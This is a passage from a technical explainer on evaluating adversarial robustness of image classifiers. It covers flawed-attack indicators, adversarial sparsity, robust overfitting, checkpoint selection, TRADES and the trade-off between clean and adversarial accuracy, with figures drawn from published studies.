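To detect incomplete optimisation, the program divides the improvement in the attack's best loss over the last ten steps by the total improvement, and flags a result of 1% or more. For example, if the best loss improves by 0.06 in the last ten steps and 1.5 in total, the result is 4%, so the attack needs more steps.

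The order of the checks saves computation. An evaluator tests for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on about ten inputs before running the full attack, since either problem would make that attack useless. After the attack, the evaluator checks the next three indicators and repeats the attack on the affected inputs. If the attack still fails without an explanation, the evaluator finally runs an unconstrained attack on a small sample.

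Silent success is especially relevant to scores above clean accuracy. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries.

They re-evaluated seven defences on 100 inputs each, using budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for MNIST:

| Defence | Original attack | Repaired attack | Main repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Use raw class scores |
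| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 9% | Average over random draws, keep the best copy, take more steps |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% | The same three repairs |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Take 100 steps instead of 10 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 77% | 1% | Normalise the gradient and take 100 steps instead of 50 |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% | Use BPDA and aim for confident mistakes |
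| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% | Take more steps and avoid the "reject" class |

The samples are small, but sampling error cannot explain drops of this size. Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences whose original evaluations were already known to be wrong, so the results show that the indicators flag known failures but do not show how often they would find new ones. No indicator appeared for an undefended network, which scored 0%, or for an adversarially trained one, which scored 48%.

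The indicators flagged six other published models because unconstrained attacks failed on at least two of the ten inputs tested for each. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable, but they do not report lower scores from repaired attacks, and an attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still work well within 8/255.

None of the six indicators tests whether the model reads the label from the perturbation, so they don't replace the random-label test.

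### What to report

A reader should be able to reconstruct how an attack changed the model's answers. For the 1,000-input example, a report would include these figures:

| Figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 600/1,000 = 60% |
| Single-attack score | 640/1,000 = 64% |
| Estimated worst-case score | 510/1,000 = 51% |
| Attack success rate, out of initially correct predictions | 90/600 = 15% |
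| Corrected predictions, out of initial mistakes | 130/400 = 32.5% |
| Change in accuracy | +4 points (95% interval: 1 to 7 points; McNemar's p ≈ 0.007) |

The worst-case accuracy here is an upper bound computed from one attack and the clean inputs. For reports that cover several attacks, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends a short table of different, well-tuned attacks over a long table of similar ones.

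The report should also state the distance, budget, loss, number of steps, step size and number of random restarts. If the score is above clean accuracy, the report should include which label the attack used and whether it returned the last copy or the most harmful one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting accuracy against the budget, because a score at one budget may not represent the model's behaviour at others. Releasing the code and the trained model lets other people check everything else, as Carlini did with SABRE.

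### Adversarial sparsity

Two models can have the same adversarial accuracy even if harmful perturbations are much rarer for one of them. A single harmful perturbation is enough to make an input count as wrong, and a million have no further effect. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, proposed adversarial sparsity to measure the difference. For a CIFAR-10 image and the ℓ∞ distance, the calculation works like this:

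1. Choose a random perturbation that moves each of the 3,072 colour values up or down by the full budget.
2. Put the colour values in random order and let PGD change the perturbation only at the first m of them.
3. Search for the smallest m at which PGD makes the model give a wrong answer.
4. Repeat with 100 random starting perturbations and average the results.

A higher average means an attacker must control more of the image, which suggests that harmful perturbations are rarer. For the ℓ2 distance, the measure is the angle the attacker must move away from a random direction.

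An undefended ResNet-18 had an ℓ∞ sparsity of 56.8, while adversarially trained networks had values from 202 to 277. Two of the trained networks had the same adversarial accuracy, 57.5%, but sparsities of 209 and 227. The network with a sparsity of 227 was therefore somewhat harder to attack on the inputs where an attack could still succeed.

Sparsity can also distinguish between models that all have 0% adversarial accuracy. JPEG compression left a ResNet-18 at 0% but raised its ℓ∞ sparsity from 56.8 to 80.9, so it blocked some harmful perturbations. Feature squeezing, another preprocessing defence, raised it only to 60.1. Neither defence increased ℓ2 sparsity.

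Comparing two models' sparsity is harder when their adversarial accuracies differ, because Olivier and Raj average sparsity only over inputs where an attack can succeed. A ResNet-18 with 47.19% adversarial accuracy had a sparsity of 277, while a much larger network with 65.83% had a sparsity of 202. The larger network may have become robust on the easier inputs, leaving only the most fragile ones in its average. Measuring both models on the same inputs would make the comparison fairer.

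Sparsity also depends on how well PGD works, so gradient masking can inflate it, as it does adversarial accuracy. The formal definition of sparsity counts any perturbation that changes the model's prediction, including one that corrects an error, while the published algorithm searches for predictions that differ from the true label. The two agree if the evaluator includes only inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack.

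## Using adversarial accuracy in adversarial training

Developers also measure adversarial accuracy during training to track a model's progress and decide which version to keep. It suits both purposes because it is close to what adversarial training is meant to improve.

### The min-max objective

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write the aim of adversarial training as

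minimise over θ: Σᵢ max over δ of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

The sum is over the training images, and δ is any perturbation within the budget. Mądry and colleagues described this minimisation problem, which contains a maximisation problem that PGD solves approximately.

If the loss were 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its average over all images would be the adversarial risk, or 1 minus the worst-case accuracy. Training uses cross-entropy as a smooth substitute for this error count, because a tiny change in θ usually leaves the count unchanged and so gives no gradient to follow. Zhang and colleagues note that minimising the count is also NP-hard in general, even with a perturbation budget of zero.

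The objective includes every training image, whether or not the model classifies the clean version correctly. If the model classifies both the clean and the perturbed picture of a frog as a truck, the loss is high and training adjusts the model toward the correct label. The picture also counts as an error in adversarial accuracy.

Loss is an imperfect substitute for accuracy, because a perturbation can raise the loss without changing the model's answer. Wei and colleagues call this a "pseudo-attack". Both loss and accuracy are therefore worth recording.

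### Why attack success rate cannot replace it

Attack success rate covers only the predictions that were right before the attack, so a model can score well by having few of them. The table compares three models on a test set with ten equally common classes, assuming that the attack corrects no mistakes:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer | 10% | 0% | 10% |
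| A | 95% | 40% | 57% |
| B | 70% | 20% | 56% |

A model that always gives the same answer is useless, but its attack success rate is zero because no attack can change its answer. B has a lower attack success rate than A because it loses a smaller share of its correct predictions, but A has slightly higher adversarial accuracy because it had more correct predictions before the attack. Out of 1,000 inputs, A ends with 570 right and B with 560. If the attack also corrected 11 of B's 300 mistakes and none of A's, B would end with 571 right and overtake A.

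Training a model to minimise attack success rate could make it worse. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, the model classified 600 correctly, and the attack made it misclassify 90 of those. If further training made the model misclassify the same 90 inputs even without the attack, the success rate would fall from 15% to 0%, but clean accuracy would fall from 60% to 51%. Adversarial accuracy would stay at 51% and so would not show the drop in clean accuracy, which is one reason to report both.

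Something similar happens in real experiments. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter updates. Training a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches, largely failed with AdamW. The best AdamW version classified 17.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 12.9% under attack. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the figures were 70.2% and 34.3%. If the attack corrected no mistakes, its success rate was 24% against the failed network and 51% against the working one.

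Attack success rate is the better measure of what the attack itself did. You can't tell from adversarial accuracies of 57% and 56% that the attack broke 380 of A's predictions and only 140 of B's. An operator who already knows how often each model fails in ordinary use may want the attack success rate instead. It is also useful for comparing attacks on models with different clean accuracies, because it excludes mistakes the models make without an attack.

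### Following batches and choosing a checkpoint

Adversarial training already perturbs and classifies each batch, so counting the correct predictions to get adversarial accuracy takes almost no extra computation. The result is noisy, however. With 128 images in a batch and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/128), or 4.4 percentage points, so two batches can easily differ by several points by chance. Averaging over many batches reduces this noise, but the average still measures accuracy on images that the network is training on and may be memorising.

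Scores on new images can also jump from one epoch to the next. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, traced sudden drops in a small artificial problem to a decision boundary that had moved a long way within a single epoch. Their remedy is to mix the old and new parameters after each epoch:

θ = λ · θ_previous + (1 − λ) · θ_current

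They increase λ as training goes on, so that later epochs change the network less.

During training, developers save copies of the network's parameters, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the highest adversarial accuracy on images held out of training. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of CIFAR-10's training images for this. The checkpoint they chose had 53.1% adversarial accuracy on the test set, where the best checkpoint had 53.3%. Choosing on the test set would have gained only 0.2 points and made the test unfair. The chosen checkpoint's score on the held-out images is also likely to be slightly too high, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, so the published figure should come from separate test images.

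The held-out attack also has to cover the types of perturbation the model needs to resist. Yan and colleagues trained a wide 34-layer network against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations, using a new optimiser, Muon. Between the best checkpoint and the last, its accuracy fell from 40.0% to 37.9% under ℓ∞ attacks and from 47.7% to 11.1% under ℓ1 attacks. A developer who tracked only ℓ∞ accuracy would have missed the much larger drop under ℓ1.

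For models trained with a single-step attack, catastrophic overfitting makes the free score on each batch rise just as the model loses its robustness. A periodic check with multi-step PGD on held-out images detects this, as long as it uses enough steps. (Three were too few in Pan's experiment.)

Running this check once per epoch adds about 10% to the computation of FGSM training. An epoch on 50,000 images takes roughly 100,000 gradient calculations, one per image for the attack and another for the update, while ten steps of PGD on 1,000 images take 10,000. The collapse can happen within 100 training steps, and an epoch with batches of 128 has about 390, so the check may come too late to prevent it. The training program therefore needs to keep a checkpoint from before the collapse.

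### Robust overfitting

During adversarial training, adversarial accuracy on new images often peaks and then declines, even as it keeps rising on the training images. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting. In ordinary training, by contrast, accuracy on new images usually keeps improving slowly or levels off. Robust overfitting is separate from catastrophic overfitting, and it also affects networks trained with multi-step PGD.

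They found it when they repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. The learning rate, which sets the size of the parameter updates, was cut after 100 and 150 epochs. Shortly after the first cut, adversarial accuracy peaked at 56.8%. By the end of training, it was down to 48.6%. The table adds their results on other datasets and some of Yan and colleagues' recent ones, all for the ℓ∞ distance:

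| Study | Dataset and training | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| Rice and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| Rice and colleagues | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| Rice and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| Yan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255, SGD | 44.1% | 37.2% |
| Yan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255, Muon | 46.7% | 43.8% |
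| Yan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255, SAM | 46.1% | 46.2% |

The two studies used different networks and attacks, so figures are comparable only within the same row or within the same study and dataset. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) perturbs the parameters during training to find a region where the loss changes slowly. It avoided the decline here, but each update needs two gradient calculations for the parameters instead of one.

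Clean accuracy does not reveal a drop in adversarial accuracy. In Yan and colleagues' SGD run, clean accuracy rose from 80.0% to 82.5% while adversarial accuracy fell by almost seven points. A developer who chose checkpoints by clean accuracy would have kept the less robust checkpoint.

The usual remedy is early stopping, which means ending training when the held-out score stops improving, or going back to the best checkpoint afterwards. Going back is safer because the score moves up and down between epochs, and stopping at the first plateau could miss a large later improvement. In Rice and colleagues' runs, the largest improvement came just after the first learning rate cut.

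Rice and colleagues tried several standard treatments for overfitting on a smaller network, including penalties on large parameters and training on partly masked or blended images. None did better than early stopping alone when they trained to the end. Combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images that another classifier had labelled gave the only clear improvement, raising the best adversarial accuracy to 59.8%. Larger networks were more robust but still lost accuracy after their peak.

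*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) offers an explanation. For each of several network designs, Lee and Chung trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and examined each network at its most robust epoch. All 60 ResNet-18 networks failed on the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. For a wider 34-layer design, all 60 failed on the same 1,559. Lee and Chung call such images robustly unlearnable for a given design, because a network of that design cannot represent the features needed to identify them under attack.

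According to their theory, training continues as follows:

1. The network learns the robust features it can represent, and its loss on most images becomes small.
2. The unlearnable images still have a high loss, so they dominate the later updates.
3. The network lowers that loss by memorising random details of those images.
4. An attacker can then use the memorised details to change the network's answers on new images.

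Lee and Chung proved this for a simplified two-layer network with two classes. The network's robust test error approaches zero without unlearnable images, but a few of them keep it at or above about one half, no better than guessing, even though the network learns the useful feature in both cases. They then replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in a CIFAR-10 training set with unlearnable ones, and the overfitting worsened as the share grew.

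The number of unlearnable images cannot be the whole explanation. The wider design had far fewer of them than ResNet-18, but in Yan and colleagues' SGD runs it lost 6.9 points after its peak, while a network closely related to ResNet-18 lost 4.1.

### Comparing finished models

Adversarial accuracy is the main figure for comparing robust models in benchmarks, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. A fair comparison requires the same attack, budget and rule for choosing checkpoints. Rice and colleagues found that TRADES had gained much of its apparent advantage from early stopping. Its published adversarial accuracy of 56.6% came from an early checkpoint. When they also stopped ordinary PGD training early, with the same network design and attack, PGD training reached 57.7%. When they trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%.

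*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports both the best and the last checkpoint for each method. Its own method, BETA-AT, is about as robust as the others at the best checkpoint and much more robust at the last, because it does not overfit in this way. The best-checkpoint results compare methods for a developer who stops early, while the last-checkpoint results show how much each method depends on stopping at the right time.

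Other choices can matter more than the method under test. In adversarial distillation, a "student" network learns to match the class probabilities of a robust "teacher" on perturbed images, instead of learning only from the labels. Lee and Chung tested five distillation methods on CIFAR-10 with two teachers, one confident about the unlearnable images and one unsure about them:

| Average over five methods | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Fall from peak under PGD |
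|---|---|---|---|
| Confident teacher | 84.33% | 40.68% | 7.23 points |
| Unsure teacher | 85.10% | 50.59% | 0.53 points |

The worst method with the unsure teacher scored 48.66% under AutoAttack, higher than the 43.91% scored by the best method with the confident teacher. An unsure teacher seems to help because it does not lead the student to memorise images that the student cannot learn robustly. Across a wider set of teachers, those with higher adversarial accuracy tended to produce less robust students, so that accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a teacher.

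### How TRADES weighs clean errors against changed predictions

PGD training has one loss, computed on the perturbed image and its true label. This loss can be high because the model never recognised the object or because the attack changed its answer. TRADES separates the two. Zhang and colleagues based it on their division of robust error into natural error and boundary error:

loss = CE(p(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

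As before, p(x) is the list of class probabilities, CE is cross-entropy and KL measures the difference between two lists. The first term asks for the right answer on the clean image. The second asks for the same output on every allowed version, and the weight β sets how much this counts. (Zhang and colleagues write β as 1/λ.)

The second term does not use the true label, so the attack during training searches for the greatest change in output instead of the highest loss. The attack cannot start from the clean image, where the difference and its gradient are both zero, so Zhang and colleagues first add a tiny amount of random noise. Training can also apply this term to unlabelled images.

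A model that always gives the same output makes the second term zero, and only the first term stands in the way of that solution. As β grows, training therefore accepts more clean errors in return for steadier predictions. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255:

| β | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
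|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β increases, adversarial accuracy improves less for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 gained about 4.2 points of adversarial accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost, while raising it from 1 to 5 gained about 1.1. On MNIST, where the task is easier, raising β from 0.1 to 4 increased adversarial accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

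A low β also makes training less reliable. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with β = 3 and identical settings apart from the random seed. Two of the runs ended like this:

| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

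A developer who relied on clean accuracy and ten-step PGD would choose the unstable network, although it is only about half as robust as the other under AutoAttack. Square Attack succeeded where PGD failed, which points to gradient masking. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. With batches of 256 images, this happened in all ten runs at β = 1, seven of ten at β = 3 and none at β = 6. The result suggests some caution about the top rows of Zhang and colleagues' table, which were measured with PGD alone, although Li and colleagues found the problem less often on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100.

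Two signals during training can reveal the problem before a full test. In one unstable run, accuracy on perturbed training images briefly rose above accuracy on clean ones. The other signal is the first-order stationary condition, which estimates how much further the loss could rise after the attack has finished:

FOSC = max over δ of ⟨x + δ − xᵏ, ∇L(xᵏ)⟩

Here xᵏ is the image after k attack steps, x + δ is any allowed version, and the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. A value near zero means that the attack can gain little by following the gradient further. A sudden rise means that the attack is stopping at poor points. Li and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the training images when the value passes a threshold. Some runs recovered without intervention, which is another reason to examine several checkpoints.

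### Whether the cost in clean accuracy is inherent

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) estimate in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* that advanced methods without extra data still typically lose more than ten points. Researchers disagree about whether any method could avoid this loss.

In some theoretical examples, a trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy is unavoidable. In Zhang and colleagues' example with alternating stripes, no classifier can correctly classify both the clean inputs and all their allowed perturbations. The conflict disappears if inputs of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, because their allowed perturbations then never overlap. Common image datasets usually meet this condition at standard perturbation budgets, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images can exist. It is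 harder to determine whether training can find one that also works on new images.

Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, attribute the problem to how networks learn features. In their model, each class has two features. Of the images in a class, 60% show both features, 20% only the first and 20% only the second. A network that learns only the first feature can recognise 80% of the class. In ordinary training, learning the second is always worthwhile because it adds the other 20%.

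An attack can easily disturb a newly learned feature at first, and the disturbed feature can cause errors on images that the network was classifying correctly using an earlier feature. With the illustrative values in Zhou and Pei's worked example, learning a second feature raises the probability of the right class under attack from 0% to 20% on images that show only that feature, but lowers it from 52% to 21% on images that show both. There are three times as many images with both features, so the average loss of confidence outweighs the gain, and adversarial training does not favor learning the second feature. The network then fails on clean images that show only that feature. If this account is right, better training could recover some of the lost accuracy. Zhou and Pei propose using an ordinary network's predictions as guidance.

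Other methods drop the requirement that clean and perturbed images share a class. Levi and Kontorovich (2024), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, accept that the trade-off is usually inherent under that requirement, so they give each class a second output for its perturbed images, as in the two-output defences that Yu and colleagues attacked. Their network keeps a clean accuracy of 95.01% on CIFAR-10, about the same as with ordinary training, but they do not claim to match the most robust models.

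Wang, Liu and colleagues use a similar design with softer labels. To support their view that requiring the shared class is too strict, they compared networks trained with four adversarial training methods. On more than 80% of test images, the four networks either all withstood the attack or all failed, and all four misclassified up to 40% of the perturbed images. These shared failures are also consistent with Lee and Chung's explanation that the network design is too limited to learn some images robustly.

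High scores for two-output designs need care, since Yu and colleagues' attack roughly halved the accuracy of one leading defence of this type. These designs may therefore have appeared to avoid the trade-off partly because they were tested with attacks that targeted only one of the two outputs. The leading RobustBench networks are better evidence that the trade-off can be reduced, since they combine clean accuracy above 93% with more than 70% accuracy under AutoAttack.

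### When adversarial training lowers adversarial accuracy

With few training images, adversarial training can lower adversarial accuracy as well as clean accuracy. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* proves this for a linear classifier and "directed" attacks, which remove information about the object, for example by blurring a bird or covering part of it.

In the proof, each input has one useful value, which is positive for one class and negative for the other, and many values of pure noise. Suppose the useful value is +6 or −6, and the training attack can move it by 4 towards zero. The classifier then trains on values of +2 and −2. With 50 training inputs and 1,000 values in each, it can also separate the classes by chance patterns in the noise. Because the attack shrinks the useful value, the classifier relies more on these patterns, which don't hold for new inputs. As long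 as there are fewer training inputs than noise values, allowing the training attack to move values further always increases the error under attack.

The paper explains the result with an upper bound on robust error:

robust error ≤ clean error + susceptibility

Susceptibility, also called stability risk, is the share of inputs for which an allowed perturbation can change the model's prediction. In the linear experiments, adversarial training lowered susceptibility but raised clean error by more, so adversarial accuracy fell. A developer who measured only how often the attack changed a prediction would have concluded that the training had worked.

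Experiments with neural networks gave similar results. When the attacker could place a 2 × 2-pixel black square anywhere on the image, networks adversarially trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10 made more errors under attack than ordinary ones, but with larger training sets they made fewer. Adversarial training also increased errors under attack on small sets of bird photographs when the attacker could blur the bird or change its brightness. These attacks are visible and aim at the object, so the results do not establish that training against the usual ℓ∞ perturbations fails on small datasets. A developer with few images can check whether adversarial training helps by also training an ordinary network and comparing the adversarial accuracy of both on held-out data.
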